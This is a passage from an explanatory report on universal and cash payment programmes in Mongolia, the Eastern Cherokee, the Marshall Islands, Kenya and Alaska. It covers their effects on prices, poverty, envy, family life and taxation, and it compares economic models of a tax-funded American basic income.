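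Copper prices had recovered by late 2009, and the government set up the Human Development Fund to collect and distribute mining revenue. Everyone received 120,000 tugriks ($89) in 2010, then 21,000 ($17) a month from January 2011 until the election of June 2012. The total, 498,000 tugriks, was close to the 500,000 in cash that the government had agreed to pay after protests over late payments. It had agreed to provide the rest of the 1.5 million in benefits such as tuition fees and housing deposits.

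The fund never accumulated any savings. In 2010 the cash payments cost 324 billion tugriks, almost twice what the fund received from mining. In 2011 it spent nearly 800 billion and took in about 300 billion. The government filled the gap with loans and advance payments from mining companies. In 2012 it moved $310 million out of the state coal company, which left the company technically insolvent.

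The timing made matters worse. Mongolia's economy grew by 17.3 percent in 2011, faster than any other in the world, and the government more than doubled the fund's spending that year. Economists call such spending procyclical because it adds demand when businesses are already busy and tends to stop when they need customers. Of the two hypothetical villages, Mongolia probably resembled the one with little slack.

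Inflation was relatively high while the payments lasted. Yeung and Howes think the payments probably contributed, as many Mongolians believed, but they do not estimate by how much. The mining boom would have pushed up wages and prices anyway. Public external debt also rose, from 30.8 percent of GDP in 2010 to 48.3 percent in 2012, and by 2014 about half of the fund's spending went to costs that were mostly loan servicing.

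Poor families benefited a great deal while the payments lasted. In 2011 the payment equalled 70 percent of what the poorest tenth would otherwise have consumed, and 5 percent for the richest tenth. Using the lower of two poverty lines, Yeung and Howes estimate that 33.7 percent of people were poor that year, and that 47.1 percent would have been if nobody had been paid. Like Berman in Alaska, they subtracted the payment, which ignores any effect on saving, work or prices. If the payments raised prices, the true reduction in poverty was smaller.

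The scheme quickly lost popularity. Poor people in the focus groups said they spent the money on food, clothing and household goods, while some richer people had not bothered to collect it. In polls, support for handing out mineral wealth directly fell from about 20 percent to about 10 percent. Parliament banned campaign promises of mining-funded cash in December 2011, and the universal payments ended after the next election. A payment for children returned a few months later.

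### Casino dividends in North Carolina

The evidence on children is much better for the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a small American tribe, than for either country. The tribe has shared its casino profits among its members since 1996. Each adult receives the same amount, regardless of income or work, and the tribe holds children's shares in trust until they grow up. In the early years the payments averaged about $4,000 per adult a year.

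Researchers had already begun following 1,420 children in the surrounding counties in 1993, about 350 of them American Indian. The children were 9, 11 or 13 years old at the start. A Cherokee child who was 9 in 1993 spent several more years at home with the extra income than one who was 13. Randall Akee and colleagues (2010), in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, compared the age groups among families with and without Cherokee parents:

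effect = (younger − older among Cherokee children) − (younger − older among other children)

The second bracket removes trends that affected every child in the area, such as better schools.

For the poorest households, an additional $4,000 a year raised children's education by about one year by age 21. It also made them 22 percent less likely to have committed a minor crime by ages 16 and 17. There was no sign that parents worked less. The money may have had no effect on work, or it may have led parents to work less while hiring at the casino offset the drop.

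The health results are mostly good too. Jane Costello and colleagues (2003) found that when families rose out of poverty, their children's behavioural problems fell to the level of children who had never been poor, though anxiety and depression did not change. This comparison is less convincing than the one by age, because families that escape poverty may differ in other ways from those that remain poor. Akee and colleagues (2018) later found better emotional and behavioural health in adolescence, especially among children who had started out worst. But in a 2013 study by the same group, children from the poorest households gained more weight relative to their height than children from better-off households.

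The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study included only about 350 American Indian children. The main weakness of the comparison is that something other than the payments may have helped younger Cherokee children in particular. The tribe also spent casino money on services such as health care and education, and a child who was 9 when the study began had longer to benefit from them than older children did.

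These studies provide little evidence about local prices or business, because Cherokee and other families in the same counties shop in many of the same places. The casino also brought in tourists and jobs, which probably affected local businesses more than the members' spending did. William Evans and Julie Topoleski (2002) studied tribal casinos across the United States and found that after a casino opened, jobs per adult in the surrounding county rose by about 5 percent, while bankruptcies and several kinds of crime rose by about 10 percent. Those are effects of opening a casino, and many of the tribes studied paid no dividend.

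### The Marshall Islands' payment to every resident citizen

In November 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, began paying every citizen who lives there about $200 every three months. The programme, called Enra, is one of the closest yet to a national basic income, although $800 a year is only about 6 percent of an average formal wage.

The money for the Marshall Islands payments comes from a trust fund that the United States helped build up under a treaty, the Compact of Free Association. According to the IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), the government may withdraw up to 4 percent of the main account's average value over three years each year. If it uses the money for these payments, it must pay each eligible person the same amount. A committee reviews the plan every year, and its American members hold an effective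 veto. The IMF put the first year's cost at $27 million, or 8.1 percent of GDP.

Because the withdrawal is fixed in advance, the payment per person depends on how many people sign up. Johnson (2026), in *Enra payments were made at the ECC Gym*, reports that 33,119 people received the first payment and 40,610 the second, which cut the amount from about $200 to $160. The World Bank then added $1.6 million a quarter to help people with the rising cost of living. The fourth payment, in August 2026, was $215.85 each for 40,714 people, according to *Enra payment distributed* (Marshall Islands Journal, 2026).

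Many people may just have signed up late, so the jump in registrations does not show that emigrants came home for the money. When officials checked the list against travel records, they removed only about 410 people for having been abroad too long.

The country imports most of what it consumes, which should limit both inflation and local growth. If only 20 cents of each extra dollar became local income, the formula used for Siaya would give a transfer multiplier of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, compared with the 3.2 it gave for the Kenyan grants. The IMF likewise expects most of the extra demand to go to imports. It warns that rents, restaurant meals and transport could still rise in price, and that shops may run short of goods in the weeks after each payment.

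The evidence so far is anecdotal. Johnson describes crowds in every shop and restaurant after the first payments. Marianas Business Journal's *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program* reports that the main hospital's clinics were empty as people went to collect their cheques. These accounts show that people spent some of the money quickly, but they don't show what happened to prices.

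Price data alone would not settle the question, because the war in the Middle East soon made fuel and food more expensive. PINA's *ADB approves $11.7 million for Marshall Islands* (2026) reports that the government declared an economic emergency in March. By the end of April, diesel in the capital, Majuro, cost more than $10 and taxi fares had risen from $2 to $3, according to Marianas Business Journal's *Diesel price tops $10 at the pump in Majuro*. A family whose child takes a taxi to and from school 60 days a quarter now pays $120 more, over half of the child's payment. The government was also raising the minimum wage in stages and starting a separate programme for the outer islands worth another 6 percent of GDP.

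Researchers could still use the quarterly schedule by collecting prices every week to see whether rents, meals or rice become more expensive just after a payment. They could also compare Majuro with remote atolls, where ships bring fewer goods. As in Alaska, this would detect only short-lived changes, but it would be much better than the evidence available now.

The IMF wants the government to replace Enra with payments to those who need them most. It fears that a permanent universal payment will crowd out investment, raise prices and make people less willing to take low-paid jobs. The government replies that $800 a year will hardly affect work in a country with too few jobs, and that targeting would not make the programme much smaller. It also hopes the money will persuade people to stay. *Beyond Cash*, an article by Nematova and Ryu for the United Nations Development Programme, describes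 the effect on migration as an open question.

### Why some payments last

| | Source of the money | How the amount is set | Currency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, from 2010 | higher energy prices and central bank money | fixed in rials | its own | lost over half its value in about three years |
| Mongolia, 2010–12 | mining revenue, loans and advances | election promises | its own | ended after about two and a half years |
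| Eastern Cherokee | casino profits | share of profits | US dollar | paid since 1996 |
| Alaska | invested oil fund | formula until 2016, then yearly budget | US dollar | paid since 1982, but much smaller after inflation |
| Marshall Islands | invested trust fund | up to 4% of the fund's average value | US dollar | first year complete |

An invested fund is useful because it separates the payment from the price of copper or oil in any one year. But the Cherokee dividend has lasted for three decades on current revenue. Members get a share of whatever the casino earns, so a bad year means a smaller cheque rather than a loan, as in Mongolia. The most important factor seems to be whether the payment varies with revenue or is promised in advance, leaving the government to find the money.

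None of the places that use the US dollar can print money to cover a shortfall. Iran could, and the resulting inflation, which the payment only partly caused, eroded the payment's value. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of the currency from that of other differences, such as sanctions and weak public finances. Still, the currency deserves considerable weight as an explanation, because printing money to cover a deficit raises prices so directly.

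Raising Iran's payment in line with inflation would have protected families only if revenue had risen too. Maintaining the payment's original purchasing power would have more than doubled its cost by the third year, to over 850 trillion rials. If the central bank had created that money, prices would have risen further and triggered another increase in the payment. Raising fuel prices in line with inflation would have helped, because revenue would then have grown with the payments.

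Paying out a percentage of a fund's value gives recipients some protection against inflation if the fund's investments grow fast enough. *Trust Fund Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2027 Individual Support Distribution* (Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, 2026) reports that the Marshall Islands' fund has earned an average of 7.5 percent a year. After a 4 percent withdrawal, the fund would grow by about 3.5 percent. If local prices rise by 2.4 percent a year, as the IMF expects by the end of the decade, the payment can slowly gain buying power. If they rise by 5.9 percent a year, the rate the IMF forecast for 2026, the payment would lose more than 2 percent of its buying power annually.

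The committee has approved $32 million in payments for 2027, or about $196 per person each quarter if the number of recipients stays the same. The same account may also pay for public services, so the Marshallese government could face the choice between payments and services that Alaska's legislators make every year. Good investments and a stable currency would not protect the payment from that choice.

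## How neighbours, couples and communities respond to the money

Paying a whole village can change how people treat one another as well as what they buy. Neighbours may become envious, relatives may ask for a share, and couples may quarrel more or less. The two large Kenyan trials provide the best evidence because researchers asked about these matters in both paid and unpaid villages.

### Envy

The best-known evidence of envy comes from an earlier, smaller Kenyan trial. GiveDirectly held a lottery among poor households in 60 villages and paid only the winners, an average of $357 each, as Murray reports on SciDev.Net. In *Your Gain Is My Pain* (2015), Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro found that households that lost the lottery became less satisfied with their lives, especially in villages where the lottery happened to give their neighbours more money.

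In the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing*, the economist Berk Özler points out that this loss was larger than the recipients' own gain. The losers' spending and possessions fell too, so they may have been unhappy partly because they were poorer. Most of these effects faded over time. In a 2019 version of the paper, the decline on an overall measure of well-being was about half the size of the recipients' gain. It came entirely from life satisfaction, meaning how people judge their lives as a whole. Happiness, stress and depression did not get worse.

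A small formula shows why this matters for a universal payment. Suppose that a payment of *T* raises a person's satisfaction by *aT*, and that the same payment to all the neighbours lowers it by *bT*. Someone who gets nothing while the neighbours get *T* loses *bT*. If everyone gets *T*, each person's satisfaction changes by

*aT* − *bT* = (*a* − *b*)*T*

If *b* is as large as *a*, a universal payment makes everyone richer without making anyone more satisfied. Özler thought that comparing all eligible households in paid and unpaid villages would probably have shown no effect on well-being.

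In the Kenyan basic income trial, Banerjee and colleagues asked people to place their current lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). The average was 4.39 in unpaid villages and about 0.2 higher in each of the three groups of paid villages. The gain is small but statistically clear, so envy within the village did not cancel the benefit of the money. However, people in paid villages may have felt better off partly because they knew that the next village got nothing. A national payment would remove that comparison. Because the trial paid only some villages, it can't show how much of the gain would remain under a national payment.

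Egger and colleagues found no sign of envy in the 653-village trial. Recipients' psychological well-being rose, while non-recipients' psychological well-being, health and sense of safety from crime did not get worse.

Özler suggests in his post that the two results may differ because people are less hurt by missing out when they can see the rule behind the decision. He gives the example of a university that promotes one of two equally qualified lecturers without explanation. The other would be less hurt, he argues, if the university had used a published scoring formula. In the smaller trial, the losers were as poor as the winners and had missed out by chance. In the 653-village trial, everyone in a paid village could see that the money went to households with thatched roofs. Özler and his co-authors had also found more psychological distress among Malawian girls who were eligible for a cash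 programme but did not get an offer when other girls nearby did. The siblings of girls who got the money felt better.

The neighbours' finances also differed. Non-recipients in the 653-village trial gained from the extra local business, while the lottery losers spent less. People have less reason to resent recipients who bring their shops more business. Research from Tanzania gives this some support. Ferrer i Carbonell (2022) finds that people with strong community ties are more satisfied with their lives when their neighbours prosper, and lists possible reasons, such as being able to turn to richer neighbours in hard times.

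Measurement may also explain part of the gap. The 653-village trial used an index that combines several aspects of psychological well-being, which could hide a modest fall in life satisfaction alone. Most interviews took place about 11 months after the last payment, when some of the envy might have worn off. But envy doesn't always fade so quickly. *Cash Transfers and Social Preferences of Children* (Haushofer, Larreboure and colleagues, 2023) studied another Kenyan programme, which gave $1,076 to randomly chosen households. Three years later the economic gains had gone, yet there was some evidence of lower well-being among adults and children in neighbouring households that had received nothing.

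The harm seems most likely to come from randomly excluding some households, because all three studies that found harm did this. A universal payment excludes nobody inside the area, but it might still cause resentment among people who narrowly miss out, such as newcomers who arrive too late to qualify.

### Did payments make villages more equal?

Giving money to the poorest third of a village did not make the village noticeably more equal. Egger and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same amount and 1 when one household has everything. The coefficients for spending and wealth did not fall significantly in the paid villages, and the wealth coefficient rose slightly in the unpaid villages. This is probably because the money soon reached better-off neighbours through their businesses and wages.

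Universal payments in the basic income trial reduced inequality more clearly, but only in some kinds of wealth. In unpaid villages, a household at the 75th percentile owned 5.6 times as much, excluding land and buildings, as one at the 25th. The ratio was between 1.1 and 1.6 lower in paid villages. This is expected, because an equal payment adds proportionally more to a small stock of livestock and furniture. The Gini coefficients for income and total wealth did not change, probably in part because land makes up most of people's wealth and its reported value rose for those who already owned it.

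### Relatives who ask for a share

Recipients in the 653-village trial gave little of their money away. Their net giving to other households rose by about $7 a year in PPP dollars, and the margin of error rules out much more than $33, compared with a grant of $1,871. *Informal Taxation Responses to Cash Transfers* (Walker 2018) found that recipients sent about 25 percent more, mostly to family members. This increase was less than 1 percent of the grant because they had been sending so little before. In the basic income trial, lump-sum households also sent about 25 percent more than households in unpaid villages. The increases in the other two groups were smaller and could be due to chance.

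People may give little to relatives because they hide their money, so small gifts do not prove that relatives exert little pressure. Jakiela and Ozier (2016) tested for this hiding in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?* They gave people in Kenyan villages money to invest and varied at random whether others could see the returns. When the returns were visible, women invested in a way that concealed how much they had started with, even though they could expect to earn less. The effect was strongest among women whose relatives were at the session. The women behaved as if they expected to lose more than 4 percent of any income that others could see, and nearly twice that if relatives could see it.

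People can't hide a universal payment because everyone knows the amount, but relatives who are also paid have less reason to ask for money. The small gifts in the basic income villages suggest that paying relatives too at least prevents a surge in sharing. Some relatives live in unpaid villages or in Nairobi and would still have a reason to ask, but a national programme would pay them as well.

Haushofer and colleagues measured generosity in 4,022 children, using survey questions and games played for real rewards. They found no consistent difference between the children of recipients, the children of unpaid neighbours, and a control group.

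### Village leaders left the grants alone

Kenyan villages receive no set funding from the central government. Local leaders therefore collect contributions for things like wells and roads, and rely on social pressure to make people pay. Walker calls this informal taxation. More than 40 percent of households had paid it in the previous year, and the average household paid 2.5 percent of its income. Poorer households paid less in shillings but a larger share of their income.

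Leaders usually ask for more when a household's income rises. Walker calculates that recipients would have paid about 165 shillings more a year if leaders had treated the grant like other income. The measured increase was 14 shillings (about 16 US cents), and the top of the margin of error was only 53 shillings. Leaders knew about the grants but kept charging recipients based on what those households had earned before. They also took no more from recipients for funerals, weddings or bribes, according to the IGC's *Informal taxation in rural Kenya*.

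Paid villages therefore got no more wells or roads than unpaid ones. Walker considers this a missed opportunity. A typical paid village received about $30,000, and leaders could have raised $545 of it at the average rate of informal tax. Protecting a spring from contamination costs about $600, and 45 percent of households relied mainly on an unprotected water source. But leaders may have thought it unfair to tax a gift meant for the poorest people in the village.

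A regular payment to everyone weakens that argument, since it is neither a one-time gift nor only for the poor. Walker also found some evidence that leaders respond more to lasting changes in income than to temporary ones. The basic income trial should show whether leaders would tax a long-term payment. After almost two years, neither the formal nor the informal taxes that households paid had changed significantly. In villages promised twelve years of payments, the estimated change was slightly negative.

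Other aid organisations may have responded more than the leaders did. Unpaid villages in the basic income trial had an average of 0.56 aid organisations, not counting GiveDirectly and the research group that ran the surveys. The average was 0.25 lower in the two-year villages and 0.19 lower in the lump-sum villages, with no clear difference in the twelve-year villages. If aid organisations avoid places where someone else is handing out cash, part of the payment replaces other help. Banerjee and colleagues do not think these organisations had been a major source of money, so the loss was probably small.

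### Couples, depression and drinking

The money can change a person's standing in the family. Caren, a young woman in western Kenya, received $1,500 from GiveDirectly in 2011 and moved with her husband out of her mother-in-law's house. Haushofer, Shapiro and Thomas report that her mother-in-law came to respect her more. The table gives the average results on home life and drinking from the basic income trial, and "n.s." again marks differences that are not statistically significant.

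| | Unpaid villages | Twelve-year | Two-year | Lump-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk of depression | 47% | −8 points | −7 points | −4 points |
| Sense of control over one's life (score) | 16.75 | −0.20 | −0.07 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) |
| Domestic violence (index) | 0 | −0.05 (n.s.) | −0.06 (n.s.) | −0.08 |
| Had a drink the previous night | 6% | 0 (n.s.) | −1 point (n.s.) | 0 (n.s.) |
| Villagers thought to drink every day | 9.3 | −2.3 | −1.2 (n.s.) | −1.9 |

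The fall in depression is the most reliable of these results. It was about twice as large in the twelve-year villages as in the lump-sum villages, even though incomes grew most where people got a lump sum. Banerjee and colleagues think lump-sum recipients may worry because they have no further payments coming. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since the other two groups had received a payment in the month or so before the interview.

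Recipients' sense of control over their lives fell by about 1 percent of the average score, which is odd because one would expect a guaranteed income to raise it. Perhaps people who depend on a monthly payment from a foreign charity feel that someone else is in charge. But the fall is small and statistically significant only by a lenient standard, so it doesn't need much explanation.

Domestic violence seems to have fallen a little. Interviewers asked women by phone whether anyone had threatened them, hit them or thrown something at them in the past 30 days. Only the lump-sum result is statistically significant, but the estimates for the three kinds of payment are too similar to conclude that one works better than another. There is no sign that violence fell most in the twelve-year villages, even though a woman there who left her husband would keep her own payments for another decade, but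 the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out.

Haushofer and Shapiro (2013) reported suggestive evidence from the first GiveDirectly trial that domestic violence also fell in unpaid households in the same villages as paid ones. Money can't easily explain the fall among unpaid households, which were if anything poorer. Women who saw their neighbours treated better might have become less willing to put up with violence, or men less willing to be known for it. However, Egger and colleagues did not find the same improvement in the much larger 653-village trial. They found almost no change in an index of women's empowerment among recipients, and no increase in violence among non-recipients. Cash probably did not make violence worse, and it may have reduced it in some places.

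People reported no change in their own drinking, but they thought fewer of their neighbours drank every day, and they were less likely to call alcohol a problem in their community. They may have understated their own drinking. If 6 percent of people have a drink on any given night, the average must be at least 0.4 drinks a week, but people reported an average of only 0.28. Reporting on neighbours is less embarrassing, but it is partly guesswork, and people who feel better about their village may also judge its drinkers more kindly.

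Businesses that made or sold alcohol earned more in the twelve-year and lump-sum villages, which would suggest that people drank more. But both increases are statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and they come from surveys in 2019 and 2020. People were asked about their drinking in late 2022, when only the twelve-year villages were still receiving payments. Drinking could have risen at first and fallen later, or the sellers could have found customers from other villages. In the 653-village trial, spending on alcohol, tobacco and gambling did not rise significantly. These results give little support to the fear that people will spend the money on drink, but the evidence that drinking fell is also weak.

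### Why some households refused the money

Some people refuse GiveDirectly's money because they don't believe the offer. When it expanded in 2015 into Homa Bay, a county just south of Siaya, about 45 percent of the households it approached turned the money down. Before that, usually only a few percent had refused.

According to GiveDirectly, many people found it hard to believe that a stranger would give them so much money and want nothing in return. Some explained the offer with rumours that the money came from a cult or from devil worshippers, who would demand something later. Their suspicion was understandable, because someone who offers a year's income for nothing is usually running a fraud, and a poor family has more to lose from a fraud than most. Other charities had met similar suspicion in Homa Bay.

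Familiarity with GiveDirectly probably reduces refusals. It had worked in Siaya for years before the basic income trial began. Banerjee and colleagues found 92 percent of their sampled households in the paid villages in GiveDirectly's records, so at most 8 percent refused. Some of those were missing for other reasons, such as disagreements about village boundaries. Paying everyone at once may also weaken rumours, because people soon see that nothing bad has happened to their neighbours. But it could equally allow a whole village to refuse together if a respected pastor or elder speaks against the money.

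A government that sends payments automatically would face fewer refusals than a charity that needs each household's consent. People might still distrust the government, for instance if they suspected that the payments were a way to buy their votes or track them.

### What Alaskans think of their dividend

Alaskans' attitudes to their universal dividend have changed a great deal since the first payment in 1982. In 1984, 71 percent said they would rather end the dividend than have a state income tax. In 2017, 64 percent of Alaskan voters preferred the tax when a phone survey gave them the same choice. The Economic Security Project, an American group that favours cash payments, commissioned the 2017 survey.

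One explanation is that people come to regard a payment as their right once they have received it for long enough. The timing of the surveys could also explain some of the change. In 1984 Alaska had only recently repealed its income tax, so many people remembered paying it, while the 2017 survey came a few months after the governor had cut the dividend in half. Self-interest could produce the same answer, since ending a $1,000 dividend costs a family of four $4,000 a year, and many families would pay less than that under a modest income tax. The sponsor also had a view on the issue, though that matters less for a simple choice than for a vaguely worded question.

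People can feel entitled to the dividend as their share of the state's oil and still expect their neighbours to have jobs. In the 2017 survey, most Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on work.

Views about unearned money also differ within a single region. For *How Fair Shares Compare*, Jakiela ran experiments in western Kenya in which people divided money that came partly from effort and partly from luck. Villagers generally did not give more to those whose effort had increased the total, but more educated people and people from villages closer to the road did. If schooling and trade strengthen the belief that people should earn their money, a basic income might meet more moral resistance in a rich country than it did in Siaya.

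### Two years or a generation

Most of the Kenyan results cover about the first two years. That is long enough to detect envy, quarrels and requests from relatives, which should appear soon after the money arrives. Beliefs about work probably change more slowly, because people learn them from their parents and have usually chosen an occupation before the payments start. Stable working hours after two years are therefore weak evidence of how the next generation will behave. In Dauphin, weak signs that neighbours influenced one another's decisions to leave work appeared within three years, but nobody could follow this further because the payments stopped.

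The older programmes are less informative than their age suggests. Alaskans born since 1982 have grown up with the dividend, but it was never enough to live on, so it can't show what happens when work becomes optional. The results for Eastern Cherokee children, who grew up with larger payments, are encouraging, but the casino was also bringing the tribe jobs and public services, which may explain some of the benefit.

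The twelve-year villages in Kenya are a better test. GiveDirectly told 15- to 17-year-olds there that their payments would begin when they turned 18. They could choose between school, work and marriage knowing that they would have a basic income as adults, at least until 2030. Researchers could compare their choices with those of teenagers in the unpaid villages, and ask both groups what they expect of a man or woman who doesn't work.

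## Nationwide payments financed by taxes or borrowing

Donors funded the Kenyan grants, and oil revenue funds Alaska's dividend. Most countries would have to fund payments to all their citizens by taxing those same citizens, either now or later to repay debt. Most people would then gain less than the full payment, and the taxes could change how much they work and save.

### A $1,000 payment funded by a flat tax

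Suppose a country has five adults with an average income of $40,000. The government pays each of them $1,000 and funds this with a tax that takes the same percentage of everyone's income. It needs $5,000 from a total income of $200,000, so the tax rate is 2.5 percent:

net gain = 1,000 − 0.025 × income

| Income | Tax | Net gain | Share of an extra dollar spent | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
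| $10,000 | $250 | +$750 | 80% | +$600 |
| $20,000 | $500 | +$500 | 70% | +$350 |
| $30,000 | $750 | +$250 | 60% | +$150 |
| $40,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| $100,000 | $2,500 | −$1,500 | 30% | −$450 |

Everyone with a below-average income gains. That is three of the five people, because one high income raises the average above what the typical person earns. Of the $5,000 the government pays out, $1,500 moves from one person to another and $3,500 goes back to the people who paid it.

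Total spending rises by $650, because the people who gain spend more of each dollar than the person who loses. If a foreign donor had supplied the $5,000, spending would have risen by $2,900. The tax therefore removes more than three-quarters of the extra demand. If everyone spent the same share of an extra dollar, the tax would remove all of the extra demand.

A tax of 2.5 percent probably wouldn't change anyone's working hours much. But a payment of $12,000 would need a tax of 30 percent on top of existing taxes. Besides the income effect of the payment, people would keep less of each extra dollar they earned. If they responded by earning 10 percent less, the tax rate would have to be 33 percent, and if they earned 20 percent less, it would have to be 37.5 percent.

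### Borrowing and interest rates

If the government borrows the $5,000, nobody pays higher taxes for it this year. Spending rises by up to $2,900, depending on how much people save for the taxes they expect later. As in the two hypothetical villages, this could raise output or prices, depending on how much slack the economy has.

In a country with its own currency, the effect of the payments also depends on the central bank. The US Federal Reserve, for example, aims for inflation of 2 percent. If payments push inflation above that target, the Fed raises interest rates, which makes mortgages, car loans and business loans more expensive. Some people then buy less, which offsets part of the recipients' extra spending. In a deep recession, the central bank usually wants more spending, so it has no reason to offset it. The Siaya multiplier doesn't include any central bank response.

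### A model of an American basic income

No experiment has followed a tax-funded basic income for a generation, so economists use models. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, built a model of the American economy in which parents' decisions affect their children's earnings.

People in the model become adults at 16 and decide whether to go to college. They then choose how much to work, spend and save, without knowing their future wages. They can borrow, but at high interest. At 28 each has one child, and over the next 16 years they choose how much to spend on the child's skills. They then decide how much money to give the child, retire at 64 and die by 80. Parents care about their children's well-being, and so indirectly about their grandchildren's.

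Firms combine capital *K*, meaning machines and buildings, with effective labour *H*, meaning hours adjusted for skill:

output = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *H*^(2/3)

People's savings supply all the capital, so if they save less, firms have fewer machines and each worker produces less. Taxes on pay follow the formula

take-home pay = *λ* × pay^0.82 + cash transfer

where pay is a multiple of $28,312, the income of a typical 48-year-old without a degree. The exponent makes the tax progressive. *λ* sets the overall level of tax, and a lower *λ* means that everyone keeps less. It starts at 0.82, and the existing cash transfer is $1,632 a year.

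In the main experiment, the government unexpectedly and permanently adds $8,000 a year in 2000 dollars (about $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars) to every adult's transfer. It keeps its other programmes and lowers *λ* every period to balance the budget. The payments initially cost 18 percent of GDP.

In the long run, *λ* falls to about 0.38. Someone who earns $10,000 then takes home about $14,200 instead of $11,500, but someone who earns $28,312 takes home about $20,400 instead of $24,800. The break-even point is about $16,600, well below average income, partly because workers also pay for retired people's basic income and partly because total earnings shrink.

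According to the appendix to the published paper, output eventually falls by 19.5 percent, capital by 25.8 percent and hours worked by 21.3 percent. The average tax on an extra dollar of pay roughly doubles, rising by 34.5 percentage points. Parents spend 11.4 percent less on their children's skills and give them 31 percent less money. One measure of inequality in take-home income halves.

Daruich and Fernández combine these effects into a single measure of welfare, the percentage of consumption that people would give up to avoid the policy. People who are already adults would give up 5.9 percent on average, although about 27 percent of them gain from the policy and would support it. Someone born into the later economy, without knowing who their parents would be, would give up 21.9 percent.

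### What drives the losses

The 2022 version of the paper, which has almost the same overall results, adds the costs of the policy one step at a time:

| Who receives the basic income | Who pays for it | Welfare of adults | Welfare of their children or later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation | nobody | +27.3% | +8.4% |
| One generation | the same generation | −4.0% | −5.7% |
| Everyone, with wages and interest rates fixed | all workers | −7.4% | −28.6% |
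| Everyone, with wages and interest rates free to change | all workers | −6.0% | −22.3% |

The top row resembles a trial funded by donors. Recipients work less but spend more on their children, and both generations are better off. When recipients have to fund the payments themselves, the gain becomes a loss. Changes in wages and interest rates then reduce the loss, because capital becomes scarce and the resulting higher interest rates encourage people to save.

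Daruich and Fernández also removed some of the model's features to see which mattered most. When parents' spending could not affect children's skills, the long-run loss fell to 12.6 percent. With capital and interest rates held fixed, as if foreigners replaced any savings Americans stopped making, the long-run loss fell to 4.2 percent and living adults gained 2.4 percent. The United States borrows heavily from abroad, so the actual effects would probably fall between those in this version and the main one. It is therefore uncertain whether living adults would lose on average.

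The loss also depends on how much people's work hours respond to wages. Economists measure this with the Frisch elasticity, roughly the percentage by which people increase their hours when their wage is temporarily 1 percent higher. The main model uses 0.5. With a value of one-third, also common in research, the loss is 2.1 percent for living adults and 11.7 percent in the long run.

The model does well in some tests against real data. When its simulated people win a lottery, they earn $1.92 to $2.20 less a year for each $100 of prize money, compared with drops of $2.34 in an American study and $1.31 in a Swedish one. But such tests involve modest changes for a few people, and nobody has observed how Americans respond when the tax on an extra dollar of pay doubles. The prediction that a large tax on pay would cause losses is therefore much more certain than the estimate of their size.

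The model assumes no slack in the economy, so extra spending cannot raise output the way it seems to have done in Siaya. That assumption seems reasonable for an average year in a rich country, but not for a deep recession. The model also leaves out effects on mental health, which Daruich and Fernández say a fuller evaluation should include.

They tested the argument that automation makes a basic income more desirable by raising the share of jobs destroyed over 24 years to between 5 and 15 percent. Living adults' losses hardly changed, but the long-run loss grew from 23.6 to 30.7 percent as more jobs disappeared, because fewer workers were left to fund the payments. However, they raised productivity only enough to cancel the direct loss of output from the lost jobs, and they note that a full model of automation would specify who receives its profits. The test therefore provides little evidence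 about an economy in which machines produce much more than people do now and the government taxes their owners.

### Why other models find gains

In Daruich and Fernández's model, funding the same payment by raising the consumption tax by 38 percentage points, instead of taxing pay, produced gains of 1.6 percent for living adults and 7.2 percent for later generations. A consumption tax falls partly on existing savings, so less has to be raised from new work. But the gains were larger, at 2.8 and 14.4 percent, when the same tax increase was used to cut taxes on pay and there was no basic income. In the model, the benefit comes from the change in taxes, and the basic income reduces it.

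*The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice 2019, revised 2024) reports more favourable results. In its model, a basic income replaces food stamps, the earned income tax credit and other benefits limited to people with low incomes and, in some cases, few savings. People can lose those benefits if they take a job or save, so removing the limits encourages work and saving.

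If the government divides its current spending on these benefits equally, each household gets a small payment, employment rises from 78 to 90 percent and output rises by more than 13 percent. Welfare rises by 2.8 percent in the long run, though households with children lose because the old benefits favoured them. The welfare gain depends on a fixed cost of having a job, such as commuting. When Luduvice removes this cost, a small basic income lowers welfare.

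A payment of $12,000 a year to each household instead reduces employment. Output also falls and the consumption tax rises by 19.3 percentage points, yet welfare rises by 3.9 percent in the long run. In this scenario, the government's other spending and its debt shrink along with the economy. When Luduvice keeps them at their original levels, output is 8 percent lower and welfare rises by only 0.4 percent, even in a model that leaves out parents' investment in their children.

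In both models, a large payment reduces work and output. Much of their disagreement about welfare comes from differences in the tax used, the benefits that the payment replaces and the effects on children. Luduvice cites a model by Rauh and Santos in which a large basic income raises welfare even when it is financed by taxes on pay rather than consumption, if it replaces unemployment insurance and all means-tested benefits.

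### If people expect others to work harder

Weston (2026), in *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium*, explores how beliefs about other people could change the result. Everyone keeps a share *k* of their pay, and the government divides a share *s* equally among all *N* people. Each person also believes that if she earns another dollar, every other person will earn *d* dollars more. Her expected reward for the extra dollar is then

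*k* + (*s* / *N*) × [1 + *d*(*N* − 1)]

In a large population, this is close to *k* + *sd*. If *k* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.3, someone who expects no response from others expects to keep 70 cents. If *d* is 1, she expects the full dollar, and if *d* is 1.5, she expects $1.15. A larger basic income therefore reduces work when *d* is below 1 and increases it when *d* is above 1. When wages are constant, welfare moves in the same direction as work.

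The algebra is right, but in a real country *d* is surely close to zero. A nurse in Ohio has no reason to think that 260 million other adults will each earn another dollar because she does. The idea is more believable in a small community such as Dauphin. Weston's model also assumes that having more money does not by itself make people work less, but in the American trial it did.

The model adds a stock market. In it, a larger basic income can raise or lower interest rates and the reward investors get for taking risks, depending on wages and on what people expect of one another. Simple predictions about share prices may therefore be wrong, but the model hasn't been fitted to data and can't predict what would happen in any particular country.

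### The American payments of 2020 and 2021

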